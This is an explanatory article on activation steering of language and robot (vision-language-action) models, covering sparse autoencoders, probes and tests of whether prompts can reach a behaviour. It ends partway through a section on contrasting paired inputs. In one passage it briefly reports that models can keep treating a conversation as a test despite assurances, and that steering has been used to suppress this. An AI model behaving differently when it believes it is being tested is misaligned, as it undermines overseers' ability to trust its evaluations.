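# Steering AI models through internal features where prompts do not work

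## What is steering a model from the inside?

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It does not change the network's weights, which are the parameters set during training, or the text or image the user supplies. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, first used such edits in experiments, changing one internal quantity to see whether the output changed with it. The same edits can also control what the network does. Most of the methods come from language models, and in the last two years several groups have applied them to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

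Steering a model from the inside is appealing when instructions fail to produce the desired behaviour. For example, a robot may pick up a mug by the rim when its user wants it to use the handle, and rewording the request may not help. If a variable inside the model affects how the robot grasps the mug, an engineer could try to turn that variable up or down directly.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

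A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models that also accept images convert them into tokens too. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which assign each token a vector of n numbers and then pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

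*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in a way that makes steering easy to picture. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part reads the vector through a linear map and adds its result to it instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

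Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and every later layer can read it. An engineer who adds a vector at a middle layer is therefore doing what the layers do. The stream also has no preferred axes, since rotating it along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, and researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

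### Features and superposition

The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space and the strength of the concept as the distance along it. If the directions are d₁, d₂ and so on, and the strengths on a given input are a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The oldest illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". A feature is one of these recurring variables, for instance "this text is in French". The feature itself can be a complicated function of the input, since only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. What exactly counts as a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three definitions and adopted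 one of them only loosely. (Some robotics papers also use "feature" for a measurable property of the robot's behaviour, such as the height of a lift, which is a different thing.)

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in more concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n. Because they overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low as long as only a few features are active on any one input.

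*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If feature 1 and its neighbour are both active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto feature 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of the 72° angle between them is 0.31. The error is larger if the second feature is at 144° instead. The projection then gives 0.19, and feature 1 has almost disappeared. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, and the nonlinear steps in a network can filter out small ones.

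Because of this geometry, steering one feature also changes others unless its direction is exactly perpendicular to theirs. In the pentagon, adding one unit of feature 1 raises the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31 each and lowers the other two by 0.81 each. Superposition also explains why single neurons are poor targets for steering. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer, and when a layer has more features than neurons, many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things.

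### Sparse autoencoders

A trained network does not come with a list of its feature directions, so researchers have to estimate them from recorded activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does this. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the standard form, which has two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

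aᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features can be exactly off. The resulting list of strengths is the sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the learned direction of feature i, and b₀ is a constant offset. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

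averaged over many activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The length ‖dᵢ‖ is in the second term to close a loophole. Without it, the SAE could make every strength tiny and every direction long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged while dodging the penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their largest dictionary held about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Some SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping only the k largest feature strengths. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, used this rule on a robot model's 2,048-dimensional activations, with k = 100 and a dictionary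 of only 2,048 features.

An SAE's output is an estimate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. Changing the feature and watching the network's output is a more direct test of whether the network uses it.

### The steering step

The basic edit is one vector addition:

x′ = x + αd

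In this formula, x is the activation of a token at a chosen layer, d is the direction of the feature, α sets the strength of the push, and x′ is the edited activation, which the model uses from there on. A negative α pushes the other way. If d has length 1, the activation's component along d rises by exactly α. The direction can be a decoder vector dᵢ from an SAE, the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, or the weights of a linear probe, a linear function that researchers train to predict a known quantity from the activations. Researchers also have to choose the layer, which tokens to edit and when to apply the edit. The same push has less effect where the activation vectors are longer, so the size of α means little on its own. Other edits set a feature to a chosen value or remove it.

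The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when they held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend ten dollars, and would write about a car longing to cross the bridge if asked for a love story.

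Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it, which is true of the mechanism. But an instruction to mention the bridge in every answer would probably have produced a similar conversation. The demonstration is therefore evidence that an internal edit can control behaviour, but not that it can do something a prompt cannot.

### How a robot model turns an instruction into movement

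*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the VLA design to RT-2, a model Google announced in July 2023. Google's engineers took a language model that could already process images and trained it on recordings of people operating robots remotely. RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, then output a string of numbers for a target position, a rotation and a gripper opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. A simple task could take dozens of rounds.

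OpenVLA, an open-source model, follows the same plan. At each step it takes one image and one instruction and outputs seven tokens: three for movement in space, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Because movements are continuous and tokens are discrete, each of the seven quantities is divided into 256 bins. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the bins evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so each covers about 0.4% of that range. The underlying language model had only 100 spare entries in its vocabulary, so the developers replaced its 256 least-used tokens with action tokens (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The model is then trained to predict the next token, like any language model.

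Uniform bins are too coarse in the view of some researchers, *SA-VLA* (2026) among them, and the other main design avoids bins altogether. π0.5 has two parts. Its backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which processes the images and the instruction. Its action expert is a smaller transformer that produces the movements as continuous numbers. The expert uses flow matching, a method that starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible sequence of actions:

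A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v

A(τ) is the partly denoised action sequence, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), and δ is the step size. The expert predicts v, the direction of change, from A(τ), τ and the backbone's representations. During training, the expert receives real action sequences mixed with noise and learns to predict the direction back to the real ones.

This difference affects where an edit can take effect. In OpenVLA, a change to the residual stream travels up the single stack and alters the probabilities of the action tokens. In π0.5, the expert attends to the backbone layer by layer, so an edit to the backbone's stream reaches the expert only through the layers above the edit. *π0.5* (2025) specifies that no part of the backbone attends to the expert, so an edit inside the expert can change the movement but not how the backbone represents the scene or the request.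 Models in the same family can differ in this respect, since π0-FAST, a sibling of π0.5, compresses its actions into tokens and predicts them as OpenVLA does.

Many VLAs also produce an action chunk, a sequence of actions for consecutive timesteps, in a single run. OpenVLA produces one action per step, while π0.5 produces 50 at a time. In the version of π0.5 that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes, each action has seven numbers, so one run outputs 350 numbers. An edit during that run can influence all of them, and the robot may carry out many of the actions before the model processes another image.

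### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers can test an edit in open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, they feed the model a fixed input, such as a recorded image, and check how the edit changes the predicted action. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the action, and the model's next input is a new image of the changed scene. One complete closed-loop attempt at a task is called a rollout.

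Working in a closed loop is harder because errors can compound. The recordings that VLAs learn from mostly show an arm doing the job properly, so once the arm strays, the camera shows a scene less like the training data and the next prediction is likely to be worse. In a made-up example, if every step adds 1 mm of error and the existing error also grows by 5% per step, the arm is about 209 mm off after 50 steps, compared with 50 mm without that growth. Feedback can also limit the error. If the model instead corrects a tenth of the existing error at each step, the error levels off near 10 mm.

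An open-loop result can therefore overstate or understate the effect of steering. A push that raises the predicted hand position on every recorded image may have no lasting effect in a rollout, because the model lowers the hand again when the camera images show it too high. Or a small push may move the arm into an unfamiliar position, where the model fails at the task.

Much of the closed-loop evidence comes from two testbeds. LIBERO is a set of simulated benchmark tasks in which a robot arm manipulates household objects. DROID is a large dataset of demonstrations that people recorded by operating real robot arms in varied scenes. The name also refers to the hardware platform they used.

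### Prompting, fine-tuning and filtering

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to change a trained model: fine-tuning changes its weights, prompting changes its input, and steering changes its internal activations. Fine-tuning suits permanent, broad changes, but it needs data and computing power, can damage other abilities, and is hard to undo. A prompt takes almost no resources and lasts only for the conversation, but small differences in wording can change its effect. Steering is as easy to switch off as a prompt, since removing the added vector restores the original model. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not normally have.

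A fourth option leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two such filters. Rejection sampling draws several candidate action chunks and executes one that meets the requirement. It can only select from what the model already produces. If one chunk in a hundred is suitable, twenty independent draws will include one less than a fifth of the time. Action clipping overrides the commanded motion, for instance to keep the hand below a certain height. This works for limits an engineer can express as geometry, but it is much less obvious how to clip a motion so that the robot picks the banana and leaves the fork. A filter can, however, guarantee that a command stays within bounds. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't claim this guarantee for steering, and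 they suggest using the two together.

Prompting and steering overlap, because a prompt also changes the model's activations. But a prompt can only produce internal states that some sequence of tokens leads to, and training has fixed which words lead to which states. Adding a vector has neither restriction. However, the later layers learned to process activations produced by real inputs, and a vector scaled by a large enough α gives them activations unlike any they were trained on.

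## When can an instruction not reach a behaviour?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) that steering almost surely puts a language model into internal states that no prompt produces. The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so all possible prompts yield a finite set of activations at a given layer, in a continuous space. If a steering vector shifts one of these activations, the probability that the result exactly matches another is zero. The proof covers the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between two average activations. It also covers a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation exactly, because the activations no longer match at the next token.

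This result can't be used to test whether a behaviour is unpromptable, because it holds for practically every edit, including the one behind Golden Gate Claude. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if no prompt could reproduce the steered behaviour, but their theorem is only about exact activations. Different activations can lead to the same words, and a prompt may produce a state close enough to the steered one to give the same behaviour. People who use a robot or a chatbot care about what it does, so a useful definition of unpromptability has to refer to behaviour.

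### A definition that can be tested

An unpromptable direction is a change of behaviour that a model can make but that a fair set of instructions does not reliably produce. A test starts with something measurable, such as how high a robot lifts a cup. Let m(p) be the average height over many rollouts with instruction p, let p₀ be the ordinary instruction, and let P be the set of instructions to try. The most that prompting achieves is

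Δ(prompt) = max over p in P of [m(p) − m(p₀)]

The effect of an internal edit, with the ordinary instruction left in place, is

Δ(edit) = m(p₀ with edit) − m(p₀)

The direction is unpromptable if Δ(edit) clearly exceeds the noise between rollouts, Δ(prompt) does not, and the robot still completes its task under the edit.

A successful edit also shows that the model is able to make the change. Without that condition, every skill a model lacks would count as unpromptable. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives an example from a language model. When the model had to sum the numbers from 1 to 11, it added them one by one. After brief steering at the start of its answer, it used the formula n(n+1)/2. The steering selected a method the model already had, and the results suggest that steering cannot create a method that is effectively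 unavailable.

Noise can hide an instruction's real effect or make a useless instruction seem to work. Suppose lift heights vary between rollouts with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and each instruction gets 10 rollouts. The standard error of the difference between two instructions is then about 0.9 cm, so a real effect of 1 cm would usually go unnoticed, and a researcher might wrongly call the direction unpromptable. Trying many instructions makes false positives more likely. With 20 useless instructions, each tested independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one seems to work. Researchers can check for this by running the best instruction again with fresh rollouts.

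A fair set of instructions is harder to define. Ten paraphrases of "lift the cup higher" amount to little more than one attempt. A serious search would also try numbers, comparisons with objects in the scene, step-by-step descriptions and new commands during the task. Researchers should put about as much effort into this search as they put into choosing the direction, layer and strength of the edit. No search can be exhaustive, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A finding that a behaviour is "unpromptable" therefore applies only to the model and the search used, and a better search can overturn it.

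Buurmeijer and colleagues also define controllability in relative terms. A feature is controllable if a single rule for editing activations brings it into a target range on every input in a given collection. No rule does this perfectly in practice, so they report how often a rule succeeds. They also point out that a later intervention cannot undo a choice the robot has already made. It would therefore be unfair to compare an edit that is active from the start with an instruction that arrives after the gripper has closed on the mug.

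Unpromptability is therefore a matter of degree. If an edit raises the lift by 10 cm and the best instruction raises it by 2 cm, prompting covers a fifth of the range, which may or may not be enough for the task. In language models, either method can have the larger effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but scored 40 to 60 points lower than prompting on identities such as Marie Curie and professions such as doctor.

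### Why words fail

An instruction can fail to reach a behaviour because the training labels were too coarse. A VLA learns what words mean for movement from recordings with short descriptions. If people lift a carrot to many different heights, but every recording is labelled "put the carrot in the pot", the policy learns to produce all these heights but learns no phrase that selects one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats height as a target for internal edits. Height is plausibly a variable of this kind, and so is the choice between grasping a mug by its rim or its handle.

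A policy may also largely ignore its instruction. If a certain arrangement of objects always appears with the same task in the training data, the policy can do well from the camera image alone. A researcher can distinguish this case from coarse labelling by replacing or deleting the whole instruction and checking whether the robot behaves the same way.

A different problem arises when a language model understands an instruction but cannot comply at will. A model stuck in a repetitive loop may keep repeating itself after the user tells it to stop. A model that represents a conversation as a test may continue to do so after the user says it is real, because a test could contain the same assurance. Mishra and colleagues note that Anthropic has used steering to suppress such awareness of testing.

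The remedy depends on the type of failure. Better labels can teach a policy words for lift height. A policy that ignores its instruction needs training data in which the scene alone does not reveal the task. It is much less clear what new label would stop a loop.

### What happens when the instruction changes or disappears

Bryce Grant, Xijia Zhao and Peng Wang have run the most extensive tests of how far robot policies depend on their instructions. The November 2026 version of their paper, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, covers more than 420,000 rollouts. It tests five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions), X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. A sixth policy, ACT, takes no language and serves as a control.

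In the prompt tests, the team compared the correct instruction with an empty one, a negated one ("Don't pick up X"), a general motor command ("Move slowly"), one that named the wrong object, and one that changed partway through the rollout. The version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* submitted to NeurIPS 2026 reports 11,226 of these rollouts. The table shows success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks. In the "object" group, the scene usually makes clear which object to move. In the "goal" group, different tasks share one scene. The π0.5 figures come from the November version, and the others from the NeurIPS submission.

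| Model | Task group | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | goal | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| X-VLA | object | 100% | 60% | 60–90% |
| X-VLA | goal | 94% | 10% | 4–10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5 | goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | object | 88% | 32% | – |
| π0.5 | goal | 93% | 6% | – |

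Success here means completing the original task, so OpenVLA-OFT's 100% with the wrong object named shows that it ignored the instruction and moved the usual object anyway. On the goal tasks, the same model almost always failed at the original task once the instruction changed, so the instruction did affect its behaviour. This doesn't show that it carried out the new request, because a confusing instruction could cause the same drop. SmolVLA shows a milder version of this pattern on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, where removing the instruction lowered its success from 85% to 82% on easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on hard ones.

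The claims about language in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* became weaker between versions. The ICLR 2026 abstract, based on three models and more than 25,000 rollouts, says that "vision completely dominates language" and that policies did as well with an empty prompt as with the correct one. The March 2026 version, based on six models and more than 394,000 rollouts, says that the effect depends on the task, but still describes π0.5's behaviour as unaffected by the prompt. A linear probe could identify the type of prompt from π0.5's activations with 99.3% accuracy, and the team concluded that the model encoded prompts without using them.

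That conclusion about π0.5 did not hold up. Two tables in the NeurIPS submission disagree about its success rate with an empty prompt. One gives 77% on object tasks and 80% on goal tasks, and the other gives 0% for both. The November version, with 500 rollouts per group, reports 31.6% on object tasks, 5.8% on goal tasks and 55.0% on a third group about spatial relations. It also summarises the language results more narrowly, saying that all five VLAs encode the instruction but four of them give it less weight than vision when the scene alone identifies the goal.

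In the November version, the researchers still argue that π0.5 needs an object's name to start the task but does not use the name to determine where to reach. They changed the name, kept the scene fixed, and compared the final positions of the robot's hand. They found no significant difference in 220 rollouts on object tasks (p = 0.247) or 180 on goal tasks (p = 0.973). On spatial tasks, 60 rollouts were too few to tell whether the name made a difference (p = 0.067). As a general claim about instructions, this is hard to reconcile with the goal tasks in the table, where π0.5 needs the instruction to determine which task to do. Swapping one noun may be too small a change to redirect the arm. The researchers describe their prompts as very basic and suggest longer instructions and more ambiguous scenes as a stronger test.

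### Injecting one task into another

The same study tested the role of the instruction with activation injection, which records a model's activations in one rollout and writes them over the activations in another. The team recorded successful rollouts with the correct instruction, then injected the activations into π0.5 rollouts with an empty instruction. This recovered 88% of the lost success on goal tasks, 69% on object tasks and 62% on spatial tasks, although with 50 rollouts per group the spatial result could be chance (p = 0.13). Because the recorded rollouts had the correct instruction, the injected activations already contained its influence. This kind of recovery therefore does not show that vision dominates, although earlier versions of the study presented it as evidence for that.

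In a second experiment, the team gave π0.5 the instruction and camera images for one task while overwriting activations in its action expert with those from another. In 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts, the arm's movements matched the other task more closely than the instructed one. With random vectors of the same length, 45.5% of 200 rollouts were closer to the other task, which is about chance. So the effect depends on what the activations contain, and the size of the disturbance can't explain it.

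Results for the other models depend more on the measure used. The main measure leaves out near-ties, moments when the movement is about equally similar to both tasks. X-VLA scores 99.8% and OpenVLA-OFT 96.4% on this measure, but only 39.5% and 77.9% when near-ties are included. SmolVLA followed the injected task in 52.1% of rollouts. GR00T scored 57.0% on the main measure and 6.7% on one that uses the velocity of the hand and includes ties. The strong result therefore applies mainly to π0.5. On a physical arm, an injected π0.5 closed its gripper at the recorded position in all 50 trials, regardless of where the target object was.

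These results help explain how an edit could work where an instruction has little effect. In π0.5, the edit can act directly on the action expert. But replacing whole activations with recorded ones is much blunter than turning up one feature. It shows that the model's activations can produce the movement, but it doesn't show that a single direction controls it.

### Is it only a gap in the labels?

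One objection is that a behaviour is "unpromptable" only because nobody put the right words in the training data. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. They started with Bridge, a dataset of real robot recordings with about 38,000 ordinary task labels. Vision models located the objects and the gripper. Gemini, a Google model, then helped divide the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and wrote nearly 2 million commands. Some commands name a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a motion ("move left"). Others give image coordinates for an object, give a path for the gripper, or combine several of these types. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual label.

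To test how much the new commands could achieve, the team had a person direct the trained policy, waiting at least two seconds between commands. When the person could use all the command styles, they completed nearly all the tasks, including ones unlike the training data. Each new style also did better on its own than ordinary task labels. Pointing worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motion commands worked best for spatial relations.

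The recordings were the same, so the labels made it possible to prompt for behaviour that the robot data already contained. A user could now specify where to grasp, which way to move, what path to follow, and which of several identical objects to take. In one example, the robot had mistaken a mushroom for a hammer. A controller limited to subtasks could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot repeated its mistake. With the richer commands, the controller could send the arm "right and up to the hammer handle".

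Prompting still had limits. When told to "move left", the policy tended to move towards an object on the left instead of just going left. It also failed to recognise some unfamiliar objects by name, so the user had to point to them. The command styles that Chen and colleagues describe do not specify speed or grip force. The near-perfect success rate came from having a person watch the robot and correct it along the way, which is a much more powerful form of prompting than one instruction at the start.

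π0.7, a 2026 model from the company Physical Intelligence, continues the move towards richer training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* places it in a series of models trained with increasingly diverse context, and Physical Intelligence describes it as a steerable generalist. Grant's team considers it an open question whether its reported new abilities come from combining skills or from memorising more movements. If it combines skills, richer training could make behaviour promptable beyond the labelled examples. If it mostly memorises, each new kind of control may need its own data. Merely adding more of the same data does not seem to help. When the team fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations, injected activations took over in all 54 test rollouts each time.

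The objection is therefore largely right about variables such as grasp point, and probably about lift height. In those cases, steering gives control without relabelling the data and retraining the policy. Relabelling also requires someone to know in advance which variable users will want to control. For policies that ignore instructions, new labels help only if they break the link between scene and task, for example by pairing similar scenes with different instructions. The objection is weakest for loops and awareness of testing, because the model already has words for these behaviours.

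### Why switching from an apple to a banana is not enough

Redirecting a robot from an apple to a banana is a good test of a steering handle, meaning an internal direction that reliably changes behaviour. However well the edit works, it doesn't show that a prompt would fail, because the policy might also switch to the banana if the user asked for it.

Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words in a LIBERO scene with several possible goals. The policy then completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 with the real instruction. Adding a single direction early in its language backbone raised the filler result to 113, while a random direction of the same size gave 6. They calculated the direction from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler, so the edit partly reproduced the effect of the real instruction.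 They did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

If a policy ignores object names, redirecting it to a different object could still reveal an internal direction whose effect prompts cannot produce. Suppose an apple and a banana are on the table, and OpenVLA-OFT keeps taking the apple after a fair set of requests for the banana. An edit that made it take the banana would then have done something those requests could not. The evidence would have to include the failed requests, tested in the same scene as the edit and with enough rollouts to detect a modest effect.

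## How are features that can steer a model found?

Researchers have found directions for steering robot models by identifying candidates from the weights, by training probes on labelled recordings, and by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on unlabelled activations and then sorting through the resulting features. The choice of method matters most for behaviour that instructions do not control, because some of these methods can only find variables that someone has already described or measured.

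### Value vectors

The cheapest method uses nothing but the weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Bear Häon, Kaylene Stocking and colleagues look at the multilayer perceptron in each layer, also known as the feed-forward network. Its output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and vᵢ is the neuron's value vector, a fixed row of the weight matrix. Value vectors have the same dimensions as the model's final activations, so the researchers can multiply one by the output matrix, which turns activations into token scores, and list the highest-scoring tokens. If the list starts with "slow", "slower" and "gradual", the neuron may represent slowness. The researchers group neurons with similar lists into clusters such as "fast" or "up", either by hand or with a nearest-neighbour search. To steer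 the model, they set every neuron in a cluster to the same fixed value.

This method needs no recordings, labels or training, so the team preferred it to SAEs. Open robot datasets are small, and an SAE's features depend on the data it was trained on. However, the method treats single neurons as features, and a concept may be spread over many neurons.

The method also relies on the model retaining word meanings after robot training, which isn't obvious for a model that outputs only actions. To check, the team drew ten value vectors per layer from π0 and from PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath it. For each vector, they looked for a pattern shared by at least 4 of the top 30 tokens. This test is lenient, but vectors from the two models passed at similar rates. Fine-tuning on DROID mainly changed which action tokens the vectors promoted.

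A list of words associated with a neuron does not establish how that neuron affects the robot's arm. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a real robot running π0.5. They picked six vectors for red words such as "crimson" and six for yellow words such as "golden". The vectors' effect on which coloured chips the arm approached overlapped with that of random vectors.

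### Linear probes

With a probe, the researcher starts from a quantity and looks for its direction. Buurmeijer and colleagues run recorded inputs through the unmodified model and average the activations of all tokens at one layer into a single vector x. They pair each x with the known value of the quantity, such as the height of the hand, and fit

ξ̂ = w · x + b

where ξ̂ is the predicted value. The fit minimises squared error for continuous quantities and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, for yes-or-no ones. Each quantity gets a separate probe at each layer, and the vector w then serves as the steering direction.

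The team probed π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, and OpenVLA on a third dataset, BridgeData V2. They scored the probes on held-out data with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. At the best layer for each quantity, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the position of the hand and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. The same probes predicted the robot's next movements much less accurately. Movement scores also fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while position and orientation scores hardly changed.

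Probes may score high on position in π0.5 simply because the model receives the robot's state as numbers in its prompt. OpenVLA is a better test because it receives one image and no state, and its position probes still reached at least 0.81. Scores for movements may be weaker because human operators move less predictably than LIBERO's demonstrations, which makes the labels noisier. The team also suggests that policies trained on varied data represent several possible actions at once, which a linear function would miss.

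Every robot recording includes positions and commands. Other labels require a person to watch the rollouts, for instance to note whether the robot took a mug by its rim or its handle. The number of rollouts can be small. For their hardware tasks, Buurmeijer and colleagues reused the 50 rollouts they had recorded with the unmodified policy. In the mug task, only 7 of those used the handle. If the policy had never used the handle, the probe would have had no examples of it to learn from, so the method works for behaviours that a policy already shows occasionally.

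A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with its target. If people always lifted the red cup higher than the blue one, a probe for height could learn to detect red. Only an edit along the probe's direction can show whether that direction controls height or color.

### Sparse autoencoders on robot activations

An SAE needs no labels at the start. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA to see what features would turn up. They first subtract a learned offset and the vector's own mean from each activation, then scale the result to length 1. Calling this normalised activation x̃, the encoder is

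z = ReLU(TopK(W x̃))

where W is the learned encoder matrix, and TopK keeps only the k largest entries. The decoder's feature directions all have length 1. In place of a sparsity penalty, the second loss term deals with dead features, which never activate. Any feature that has been silent for 500 training steps has to help rebuild whatever error the active features left over, which gives it a chance to become useful.

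The team trained separate SAEs on layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both π0.5's backbone and its action expert, using data from 1,693 LIBERO episodes and 2,000 DROID episodes. They set k to 100 for the backbone and 64 for the action expert, and kept the dictionaries small because larger ones contained many more dead features.

The result is a numbered list of unnamed directions. To interpret a feature, the researchers plot its activation under the camera images of an episode and look up the episodes where it is most active. On LIBERO, feature 128 at backbone layer 5 activates when the gripper is above the target object, just before a grasp. On DROID, feature 158 activates at transitions between steps of a task, and did so 16 times in an episode with eight bottles. The researchers sampled 120 features at random from six dictionaries and could interpret 95 of them.

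An interpretable feature may still be useless for steering. A feature that stays on throughout one recorded episode is easy to interpret, but it probably has no sensible effect in another scene. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised, and they call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes and scenes.

### How many features are memorised?

To sort thousands of features automatically, the team computed four statistics for each one:

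- episode coverage (c), the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once;
- mean onset count (ō), the number of times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active;
- mean activation magnitude (ā), its peak activation in an episode, averaged over the same episodes;
- relative run length (ℓ), the average length of an active stretch as a fraction of the episode.

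They then labelled 30 features by hand, 15 general and 15 memorised, and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO it came out as

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89ō + 1.80c + 0.52ā − 0.36ℓ)

where σ converts any number into a probability. A feature is more likely to count as general if it switches on repeatedly, in many episodes and for short stretches. The DROID classifier has the same form but gives the most weight to coverage.

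At backbone layer 5, the classifiers labelled 98.4% of active features as memorised on LIBERO (2,012 of 2,044) and 94.9% on DROID (1,942 of 2,046). Across all four backbone layers, the shares were 97.4% on LIBERO and 89.2% on DROID. For an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO, the share was 99.6%.

Thirty labels are too few to support percentages this precise. When the team predicted each labelled feature from the others, the LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29. But a classifier with a true error rate of almost 10% would still get all 30 right about one time in twenty. A 10% error rate would mean about 200 mistakes among 2,044 features, and the classifier found only 32 general features in total. The team also excluded ambiguous features from the labelled set, so the accuracy applies to clear cases. The test is partly circular too, because the team used the statistics,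 among other criteria, to assign the labels.

A more specific problem is that the formula can count a feature that switches on once per episode as memorised, even if it is widespread. If a feature does so in every LIBERO episode, then ō = 1 and c = 1, and the formula without its two smaller terms gives σ(−0.51), or about 0.38, which counts as memorised. Swann and colleagues found a real case, a feature for the robot's starting pose that is active in 73% of episodes, for which the formula gives about 0.27. On DROID, a feature for grasping lids of all kinds was also labelled memorised, because it is active in only 23% of episodes and stays on for nearly the whole episode.

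So the labels support only the conclusion that most of these features are active in few episodes or just once in each. Some of the features labelled memorised are rare or brief but still general. The general share at layer 5 rises from 1.6% to 5.1% between the datasets, which is suggestive, but the team used a different classifier for each dataset. They could have estimated the share directly by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen features without looking at the statistics.

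In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), other researchers add three statistics to these four and train a new classifier on manually checked features to compare VLAs with models that also represent an imagined future. For steering, such a classifier is probably most useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a person can feasibly check 32 candidates by hand but not 2,044 at every layer.

### Contrasting paired inputs

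If a researcher already knows which behaviour to change, there is a quicker way through the dictionary. Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, collect pairs of inputs that are as alike as possible except for the correct action, such as opening or closing the gripper. They encode both inputs with an SAE, subtract the sparse codes and average over N pairs:

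v = (1/N) Σᵢ [z(xᵢ⁺) − z(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is the input that calls for the target action and xᵢ⁻ is the input paired with it. Steering adds a multiple of v to the sparse code and decodes the result.

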